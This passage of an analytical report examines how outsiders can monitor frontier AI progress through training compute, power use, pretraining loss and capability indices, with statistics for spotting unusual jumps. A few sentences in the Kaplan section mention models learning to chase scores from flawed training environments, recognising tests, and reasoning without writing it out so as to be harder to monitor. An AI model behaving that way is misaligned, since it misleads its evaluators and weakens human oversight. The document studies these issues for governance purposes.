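A rough test also supports the 4–5× range. Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020). Growth of 4× a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and 5× gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵. By February 2025, the same rates give 2.2 × 10²⁶ and 6.2 × 10²⁶, and the estimate for Grok 3 is 3.5 × 10²⁶. But a forecaster would have had to know which rates to use. Data from before GPT-3 gave 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models, which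 are much less useful for forecasting.

### Estimating a run from outside

Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training compute. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it attributes only one figure, for Inflection-2, directly to a developer's announcement. Eight of the 33 have no figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five of the 12 listed models released in 2025 have no figure. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had also exceeded the threshold.

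The best estimates of training compute come from the model's design and the amount of training data, because this method requires no guess about utilisation. For example, Lockwood reports that Microsoft's recent MAI-Base-1 has 35 billion active parameters and was trained on about 33.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mistakenly using the model's total of one trillion parameters would give 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 30 times too much, and would place an ordinary run among the largest known.

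When a model's design is secret, its training compute can sometimes be estimated from the hardware used. OpenAI disclosed that training its image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. From this, Epoch AI estimates 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation. Assuming 50% utilisation, the top of the typical range, would raise the estimate by two thirds. The arithmetic format can matter more. For the medical model MedBERT, the developers reported the chip and the training time but not the precision, so the estimate could be off by a factor of four.

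Training cost gives a rougher estimate of compute. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI estimates that training used 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The range is wide because "a few tens" is vague and the estimate also depends on an assumed price per chip-hour.

When other methods fail, analysts estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. It reads off the compute that matches the new model's score, then takes the median of these estimates across all the benchmarks. To test the method, it left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the others. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The method overestimated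 DeepSeek-V2's compute by a factor of 4.6 and underestimated that of the largest Llama 3 model by about a third.

Benchmark estimates are particularly ill-suited to detecting jumps because a better training method raises a model's score without extra compute, and an analyst could mistake the improvement for a larger run. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by fitting the curves only to efficient models. It does not use the method for reasoning models, which spend extra compute when responding to users and now include most leading models.

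Epoch AI gives each record in its database one of three confidence levels. A "confident" record should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31, each with 90% probability. Epoch cites GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the details of the model's hardware and training time come from second-hand reports.

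### What a threefold error does

When training compute grows 5× a year, a threefold error in estimating it equals eight months of growth. Suppose a developer trains a model one year after Grok 4 with 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, exactly on trend. If analysts estimate 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the model looks 0.7 years ahead. If they had also underestimated Grok 4's compute by a factor of three, the model would look 1.4 years ahead and trigger an alarm at the one-year cut-off.

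An error can also hide a jump. A run of 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP on the same date would be one year ahead of trend, but analysts who estimated its compute at a third of the true value would place it 0.3 years ahead and take no action.

The confidence levels allow a rough calculation of how often estimation errors would make a run exactly on trend appear at least five times too large. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a log scale, this would happen about 4% of the time when the estimates for the new model and the previous record are both "confident", and 21% of the time when both are "likely". The error in the ratio may be smaller if both models come from one developer, because mistakes about its hardware or utilisation partly cancel. For example, Epoch AI based its Grok 4 estimate on what it knew about Grok 3, so it may know the ratio between them better than either total.

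OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is a real example of this problem. Epoch AI first estimated its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using benchmark scores, and later raised the estimate to 2.1 × 10²⁶. OpenAI had hinted at the higher figure by describing the model as a "new order of magnitude" of compute. If Grok 3 had not come out ten days earlier, GPT-4.5 would have set a new compute record. That record would have been more than a year behind trend on the first estimate and about four months behind on the second.

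### The records since 2018

The table lists successive records for training compute in Epoch AI's data and compares each with growth of 5× a year from the previous record. It leaves out Minerva and GPT-4 Turbo, which beat earlier models by less than 10%. The first row compares ResNeXt with GNMT.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio to previous record | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
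| ResNeXt-101 (Facebook) | May 2018 | 8.7 × 10²¹ | 1.3 | −1.4 |
| Megatron-BERT (Nvidia) | September 2019 | 2.2 × 10²² | 2.5 | −0.8 |
| T5-11B (Google) | October 2019 | 3.3 × 10²² | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| AlphaStar (DeepMind) | October 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo (AI21 Labs) | August 2021 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1.2 | −1.1 |
| FLAN 137B (Google) | September 2021 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.4 | 1.0 |
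| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 | −0.2 |

Only FLAN comes close to the cut-off, at 4.9 times the predicted compute, and that figure is probably a data error. Google made FLAN by fine-tuning the base model of LaMDA, its dialogue model, and the same table lists LaMDA at only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If FLAN used about the same amount, it was never a record. The next record would be the Megatron-Turing model from Microsoft and Nvidia, at 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2021, which was 0.4 years ahead of trend. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan and PaLM would follow, neither more than 0.3 years ahead.

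None of the records since 2018 qualifies as an extreme jump. GPT-4 had the largest increase over the previous record, but it came 11 months after PaLM, and its compute was only 1.8 times what the trend predicted. Grok 3's sevenfold increase matched the trend because the previous record had stood for 14 months. AlphaStar tripled the record within a week, but the record had grown only fivefold in the three years before that. Even after AlphaStar, the record was more than a year behind a trend of fivefold annual growth starting from GNMT.

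Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the records grew 4.2× a year, which left Grok 4 half a year behind a line growing 5× a year. Using 4.2× as the baseline would raise GPT-4's score to 0.5 years and put FLAN, the one doubtful record, slightly over the cut-off, triggering an alarm.

### The newest points

A monitor most needs good data for the most recent part of the trend, which is also the least reliable. Epoch AI's table has seven models after Grok 4, up to September 2025. The largest, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a thirtieth of Grok 4's compute. A trend based on these seven would show a collapse because they are mostly models with published weights, whose developers tend to disclose enough for an estimate, while the biggest American developers release closed models. The data were already incomplete in April 2024, when Rahman and colleagues had 81 confirmed models above 10²³ FLOP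 and 86 more that might have been above it.

The notability rules create a bias in the other direction, making growth look faster. A small academic model may need several years to collect 1,000 citations, whereas a large commercial one can qualify at once through its users or benchmark scores. Recent small models are therefore likely to be missing from the list of notable models. Large models that developers never announce are also missing, and later revisions may never add them.

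Revisions can also change the size of a record. In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated Grok 3's training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and it later lowered the estimate to 3.5 × 10²⁶. Under the old estimate, Grok 3 was 0.2 years ahead of trend and Grok 4 barely exceeded Grok 3. A monitor should save the dataset as it stood on each date, because testing an alarm on revised figures would make the alarm look more accurate than it would have been at the time.

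In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run with a public compute figure is now probably GPT-6 Astra, with a reported total of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. On trend, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have arrived in December 2025, so GPT-6 Astra is more than half a year behind. The same trend puts the largest run in December 2026 at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2027, 18 months after the trend date (*Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025).

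Growth may have slowed, or the largest runs may be missing from public data. Hardware probably did not prevent larger runs. At the monthly capacity given by Lee (2025) in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, one site could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. SpaceX, which owns xAI, stated in a stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus 2 data centre, but the quoted passage gives no figure for compute.

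Spending also points to continued growth. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Chip performance per dollar grows about 1.5× a year, so their compute may be growing about 6× and 4.5× a year, respectively. But these budgets also pay for experiments and responding to users, and the share that goes into the largest training run could be falling. The missing-data explanation seems more likely, but a monitor that relies on published models cannot determine which explanation is correct.

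### The power forecast to 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast in August 2025 that the largest training runs would need 1–2 GW each by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. They estimated the starting level and growth rate separately.

They estimated the starting level by fitting a trend to the power of the five largest models at each date with usable data. The single largest run is usually above this trend, so they raised it by 0.84 standard deviations of the scatter, to the 80th percentile. This gave about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. They estimated the growth rate with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for the growth of compute, efficiency and run length. The median was the 2.6× a year mentioned earlier, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2× and 2.9×.

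Starting from 80 MW, growth of 2.2× to 2.9× a year gives 0.9 to 2 GW at the beginning of 2028 and 4 to 16 GW at the beginning of 2030. But Grok 3's site already had a capacity of 150 MW, and the same rates starting from there would give 1.6 to 3.7 GW in 2028 and 8 to 31 GW in 2030. The published range covers uncertainty about growth but not the scatter of individual runs around the trend, so a run above it would not by itself be evidence of faster growth. It also doesn't account for limits on power supply, and EPRI doubts that 10 GW runs will be feasible by 2030.

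The forecast is hard to check so far because public power figures for 2026 cover whole sites, not individual training runs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site's computing equipment had 946 MW of power in August 2026 and will have about 1.5 GW in early 2027. The forecast implies 290 to 440 MW for the largest run in August 2026, so a run on half the site would already have exceeded that range. But Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use Colossus 2, and their share is not public.

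The reported compute of GPT-6 Astra suggests a smaller run. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would need a site of about 440 MW with H100s, or 270 MW with chips as efficient as Nvidia's B200. On this evidence, the forecast of roughly 300 to 490 MW for autumn 2026 is about right, and there are enough large sites to reach the 2028 figure early.

In 2025, Anthropic predicted that frontier training would need 5 GW, spread over several connected sites, by 2027. That is 2.5 times the top of the forecast range for the end of that year. Even at the forecast's fastest growth rate, 2.9× a year, training runs would not reach 5 GW until about 0.9 years after that.

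## Gains that compute and energy figures do not show

The argument for watching compute has three premises: more capable models need more training compute, outsiders can measure that compute, and only a few organisations can gather enough of it. If all three are true, a monitor can follow AI progress by counting chips and reading electricity meters at a few sites. Outsiders can measure compute only roughly, since even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates may be off by a factor of three. The link between compute and capability is a separate problem, because it changes whenever developers find a better way to train models.

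While the training method stays the same, the link between training compute and model performance is strong. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025) found that a simple power law describes how accuracy on several popular benchmarks rises with the training budget, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed.

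The link between training compute and capability is much weaker across developers and from one year to the next. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the year's new Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Grok 4 had already used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. At least one leading developer was therefore mostly not doing the giant runs that the trend predicts, so the shortage of new compute records in 2026 probably reflects some real slowdown.

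### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It improves by a factor of three if a model that needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP last year needs only 10²⁵ this year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* combines the two quantities:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, or 1.18 OOM.

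Suppose a developer finds a method that makes training ten times more efficient, on top of the usual yearly gain. If it trains its next model on the same chips for the same time as planned, the model's effective compute is ten times the trend value, which puts it about ten months ahead, but its electricity use is normal. The developer could instead train a model only as capable as the one it had planned, using a tenth of the compute. In the earlier worked example, energy would fall from 420 to 42 GWh and power from 175 to 17.5 MW, and a monitor would record a drop in compute.

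A common estimate is that efficiency triples each year, but this is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, get about 3× a year from the falling price of using open models, after dividing out the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with an Epoch AI finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months (2.8× a year) and a 2025 guess of about 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Epoch AI's essay shows that the error bars on published estimates run from 1.1× to 300× a year. Its author guesses 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

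MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure, but it measures how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability falls after some model has already reached that level. Later developers can copy methods and train on the leader's outputs, so this rate is a better guide to how soon others will catch up than to progress at the frontier.

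The uncertainty matters because monitoring effective compute requires a baseline. If compute grows 5× a year, effective compute grows 10× a year when efficiency grows 2× a year, and 250× a year when efficiency grows 50×. A tenfold jump above the trend would therefore be one year ahead of schedule in the first case and five months ahead in the second.

### Where efficiency comes from

Better data may account for more of the gain than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of public datasets and model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newer designs by 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44×, or 1.9× a year. Patel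 and Han caution that careful filtering may help large models less, because they have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text. The study's largest runs used about one fifty-millionth of Grok 4's compute.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, can save even more compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train.

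Some innovations help large runs more than small ones, which restores part of the case for watching compute. In experiments described in the same essay, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern continues at much larger scales, some apparent software progress comes from bigger runs and would slow if compute stopped growing. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers extrapolated from runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to 10²³. The essay also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which its author thinks better data explains more easily.

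### Reinforcement learning and inference

Reinforcement learning produced the clearest recent gains that do not appear in pretraining figures. To measure them, analysts often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic has its own version with hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI scores.

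OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The 22-point gap is more than twice the 9.5 points between two of Anthropic's 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

Compute used for reinforcement learning belongs in a model's training total, but outsiders rarely know how much a developer used, and Epoch AI finds too little public data to establish a growth trend. Electricity is also harder to convert into FLOP at this stage, because generating attempts at a task uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. An observer who assumes pretraining's utilisation will overestimate the FLOP.

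The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, that the frontier's ECI began growing roughly twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. The speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed a similar speed-up in late 2025, which nostalgebraist suspects came from the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's data, nobody set a new record for training compute between December 2023 and February 2025, so a compute monitor would not have detected the first speed-up.

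Reasoning models also do better when they use more compute on each answer. OpenAI presented the results of o1 and o3 on charts with compute on a logarithmic axis. A straight line on such a chart means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* argues that such a chart alone can't show whether o1 uses the extra compute any better than brute force would. Either way, a user with a large budget can get better results from a finished model without another training run. The extra work looks like ordinary customer traffic on a data centre's meter.

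### The compute outside the final run

Final training runs take less than a quarter of research and development compute at the three companies Denain and Wu studied for Epoch AI (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026).

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
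| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the spending goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public, and Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs from published details of the models. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because about 40% of its training total is a single estimate for a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

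An observer who attributed all of a company's R&D electricity to its final runs would therefore overstate the electricity those runs used by a factor of roughly four to ten. Because final runs use a small share of R&D compute, the compute used for them could also jump suddenly. A company that uses 10% of its R&D compute for final runs could raise that to 50%, a fivefold increase, without buying more chips or drawing more power. That increase would reach the cut-off for an extreme jump without the construction that normally gives warning.

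The headroom is probably smaller in practice. The shares measure spending, and experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Some research chips may also be located where they can't join one large run. Still, the reserve is growing. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, though that sum also pays for serving customers.

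A company's total compute may be a better guide to its future models than the compute used in its largest training run, because the total includes the experiments that produce many of the efficiency gains.

### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in the text, take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

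loss = average of −ln(probability)

A language model's loss is based on the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one given 0.9 adds 0.11. More compute, better data and better algorithms all lower the loss, so it reflects efficiency gains that compute figures omit. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who for that reason considers loss a better basis for limits than compute alone. The employee was speaking personally.

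On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most AI techniques use an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a very good predictor on a huge amount of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

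Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Loss is attractive for this purpose because it summarises broad ability in one number, does not max out as benchmarks do, and might give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before the reinforcement learning stage, which may carry risks of its own.

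OpenAI's figures come from a small held-out sample of its own code, and other developers cannot directly compare theirs. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second is inside Pachocki's warning range. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but developers would still have to agree on a common test text.

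Pretraining loss can also fail to reflect much of a company's progress. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did before.

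### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his own company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The loss falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for the three Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

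The shape of the curve depends on which models it includes. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to the last of those Sonnets. It fell by 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview, at 0.250, to Anthropic's strongest internal model, which reached 0.225 in November 2026. An outsider who could test only released models would have seen about half of that second fall, from 0.250 to 0.237.

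Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 机器之心 describes these drawbacks in detail.

Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss could stop a less capable model before a more capable one. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and an index score of 137, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and a score of 149. A falling limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable. This is a strong objection to a limit based on loss alone, but a weaker one to Pachocki's proposal, which allows for other measurements.

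Developers could also make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They might change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data diverge from that of the training data. These changes need not weaken the finished product, and customers do not pay for low loss. To lower a capability score, a developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about it. However, the incentive to inflate loss comes from the limit, so loss could remain a fairly reliable warning sign if no penalty depended on it.

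Finally, a cap on pretraining could lead developers to do more reinforcement learning on smaller base models. Kaplan thinks this is riskier, because a flaw in one of the thousands of practice environments can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, misbehaviour fell as the base model grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledges that this is weak evidence, since Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests. He also concedes that stronger base models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

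Lorica also mentions the problem in Kaplan's post that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. These might then produce a large jump as soon as the limit was lifted, much like the hardware overhang after a pause.

Kaplan's counter-proposal keeps loss as an early warning. It adds capability indices, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how closely humans remain involved. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to that of staff, and test models before release. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait some days before using it to develop more capable ones. Kaplan also argues developers may be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which some US state laws begin to apply.

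### Four measures compared

| Measure | Who can observe it | How soon | How easy to game | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer exactly, outsiders by estimate | Developers during the run, outsiders usually after release | Fairly easy, through distillation or a change in what counts | Better algorithms and data, inference |
| Energy and power | Site operators and utilities | Power from the first day, energy at the end | Hard to hide at one large site, easier across several | The purpose of the load, efficiency gains |
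| Pretraining loss | The developer, and any auditor it admits | At the end of pretraining | Easy to make worse, at little cost | Reinforcement learning, inference |
| Capability index | Anyone with access to the model | After training, or after release for outsiders | Costly to lower, easier to raise by training for the benchmarks | Untested abilities, unreleased models |

Comparing the measures helps to identify the source of a gain. If loss falls while compute stays steady, that suggests better data or algorithms. If the index rises while loss stays steady, as happened between GPT-4o and o3, that suggests reinforcement learning or more compute per answer.

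Most outsiders, though, see the two measures that reflect efficiency gains late or not at all. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, and the public learned of it only because Kaplan published the figure.

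## Statistics for heavy-tailed growth

The meaning of a record's surprise score depends on how often large deviations from the trend occur. A record five standard deviations above the trend would occur about once in 3.5 million tries if deviations follow a normal distribution, but about once in 950 tries if they follow a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails.

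A quantity X has a heavy tail if, for large x,

P(X > x) ≈ C × x^(−1/ξ)

where C is a constant and ξ is the tail index. With ξ = 0.5, values above 100 are a hundredth as common as values above 10. With ξ = 1, they are a tenth as common. The variance is infinite once ξ reaches 0.5, and the mean is infinite once ξ reaches 1. In practice, an infinite mean means that the sample average never settles, because sooner or later a value arrives that outweighs all the earlier ones.

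### Models, growth factors and misses

Claims that AI compute is heavy-tailed can refer to the sizes of different models, to growth factors, or to misses from the trend.

Model sizes within a single year are very uneven. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) found that models within one order of magnitude of the largest used 90% of the training compute in 2023. In each year from 2017 to 2023, the share of compute going to models no larger than a fraction m of the largest was roughly m^k, with k between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, each order of magnitude contains about the same number of models. Such a distribution needs an upper limit, set by the size of the largest run, because otherwise its probabilities would not add up to 1. This unevenness matters to a regulator who wants to know how many models a threshold will catch, but it is little help in predicting whether next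 year's largest run will be a surprise.

Growth factors compare the largest run with an earlier one. In Epoch AI's data, the record at the end of each year from 2018 to 2025 was 1.3, 13, 2.8, 6.5, 1.4, 19, 1.0 and 10 times the record a year before. The ratio of each record to the previous one, tabulated earlier, is also a growth factor. Both kinds of growth factor depend on timing, because a record that has stood for a long time is usually beaten by a large factor.

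A monitor needs to base its surprise score on deviations from the trend on a log scale, because these account for the time between records. A least-squares line through the twelve records since 2018 rises 5.0× a year, and the records scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.27 OOM, a factor of about 1.8. GPT-3 is the furthest above the line, at twice the predicted compute, and Jurassic-1-Jumbo is the furthest below, at about a third. Both are within two standard deviations of the line. The growth factors from one record to the next look much more extreme than these deviations, although both come from the same twelve models.

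### Why taking logs does not settle the matter

Analysts often take logarithms and then assume that the result is well behaved. But a modest tail on the log scale can be a very heavy one on the original scale. Let R be the ratio of a new record to the previous one, and suppose that ln R follows an exponential distribution with mean ln 2. Then

P(ln R > x) = e^(−x ÷ ln 2)

Putting x = ln r gives

P(R > r) = r^(−1 ÷ ln 2) = r^(−1.44)

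So R has a power-law tail with ξ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A record has about a 10% chance of being more than five times the previous one, and about a 3.6% chance of being more than ten times. The mean ratio is 1.44 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 3.3, and the variance is infinite. More generally, if ln R is exponential, the tail index of R equals the mean of ln R. If ln R has a heavy tail, R doesn't have a finite mean.

If ln R is normally distributed, R is lognormal and all its moments are finite. With the same mean and standard deviation as the exponential, the normal gives a 9% chance of a ratio above 5, almost the same as the exponential, and a 1% chance of a ratio above 10. For a ratio above 100, the exponential gives a chance of 1 in 770 and the normal about 1 in 120 million. The choice of distribution therefore almost completely determines the estimated risk of jumps larger than any yet seen, though it hardly affects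 the estimates for sizes already observed.

### Testing record ratios for a heavy tail

No published study seems to have applied extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and other rare values, to training compute. The calculations in this section are illustrations based on Epoch AI's records.

The oldest test is to plot the data on two logarithmic axes and look for a straight line, which is what a power law produces. Other distributions can look straight too. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three plots looked roughly straight. Measuring the slope on a histogram can be even more misleading. For 10,000 values from a power law whose density had an exponent of 2.5, a least-squares fit gave 1.39 with one choice of bins and 1.19 with another. The reported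 margins of error were at most 0.05, so they did not reveal how far the estimates were from the true value.

A maximum-to-sum check looks at how much of a total comes from its largest member:

share = largest value ÷ sum of all values

If the mean is finite, the largest value's share of the sum shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. The same check on squared values tests for a finite variance. In Kumar and Manning's data, the largest model accounted for 78% of the year's training compute in 2018, 46% in 2020 and 15% in 2022. The dataset has about 42 models a year, and the largest of 42 draws from an exponential distribution would account for about 10% of the total on average. The 2018 and 2020 shares therefore suggest a heavy tail across models, but the 2022 share is not much evidence either way. The largest of the twelve record ratios is 22% of their sum, slightly less than the 26% expected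 from an exponential, but twelve values are too few to show whether the share keeps falling.

The Hill estimator gives a number for the tail index. Sort the values, take the k largest, and let u be the next one down. Then

ξ̂ = (1 ÷ k) × Σ ln(xᵢ ÷ u)

standard error ≈ ξ̂ ÷ √k

The method assumes that the values are independent and follow an exact power law above u. For the ten largest record ratios, u is 1.25 and the logarithms add up to 8.6, so ξ̂ = 0.86, with a standard error of 0.27. If the estimate were 0.7, the standard error would be 0.22, and reducing it to 0.05 would require about 200 exceedances. At the pace of the last nine years, collecting that many would take well over a century.

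With so few values, the uncertainty is also lopsided. Even if the ratios came from a perfect power law, the 95% interval around the estimate of 0.86 would run from 0.50 to 1.79. Almost all of that range implies an infinite variance, and the data are not enough to tell whether the mean is finite.

The choice of k and one doubtful record, FLAN, make the estimate even less certain. The table also gives the estimate with FLAN replaced by the two smaller values that count as records once it is removed.

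| Ratios used (k) | ξ̂ with FLAN | ξ̂ without FLAN |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

At k = 7, correcting a single model moves the estimate from the edge of an infinite mean to a finite variance. Clauset and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold at which the fitted curve best matches the data, but they needed about 1,000 values in the tail for this to work well. Even when the threshold is known, they advise caution with fewer than 50 values.

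To choose between a power law and a lognormal, they compare how probable each fitted distribution makes the data:

ℛ = Σ [ln p₁(xᵢ) − ln p₂(xᵢ)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two fitted densities, and a positive ℛ favours p₁. Dividing ℛ by its expected random variation allows the test to return "undecided". For the twelve record ratios, ℛ slightly favours a lognormal over a power law, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about a third of the time, so the test is undecided. Clauset and colleagues point out that the choice can still matter enormously when extrapolating to rare events, even if the data cannot distinguish the candidates.

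### Excesses over a threshold and yearly maxima

Extreme value theory avoids having to know the whole distribution. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare its main result to the central limit theorem. For most familiar distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

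P(X − u > x | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξx ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

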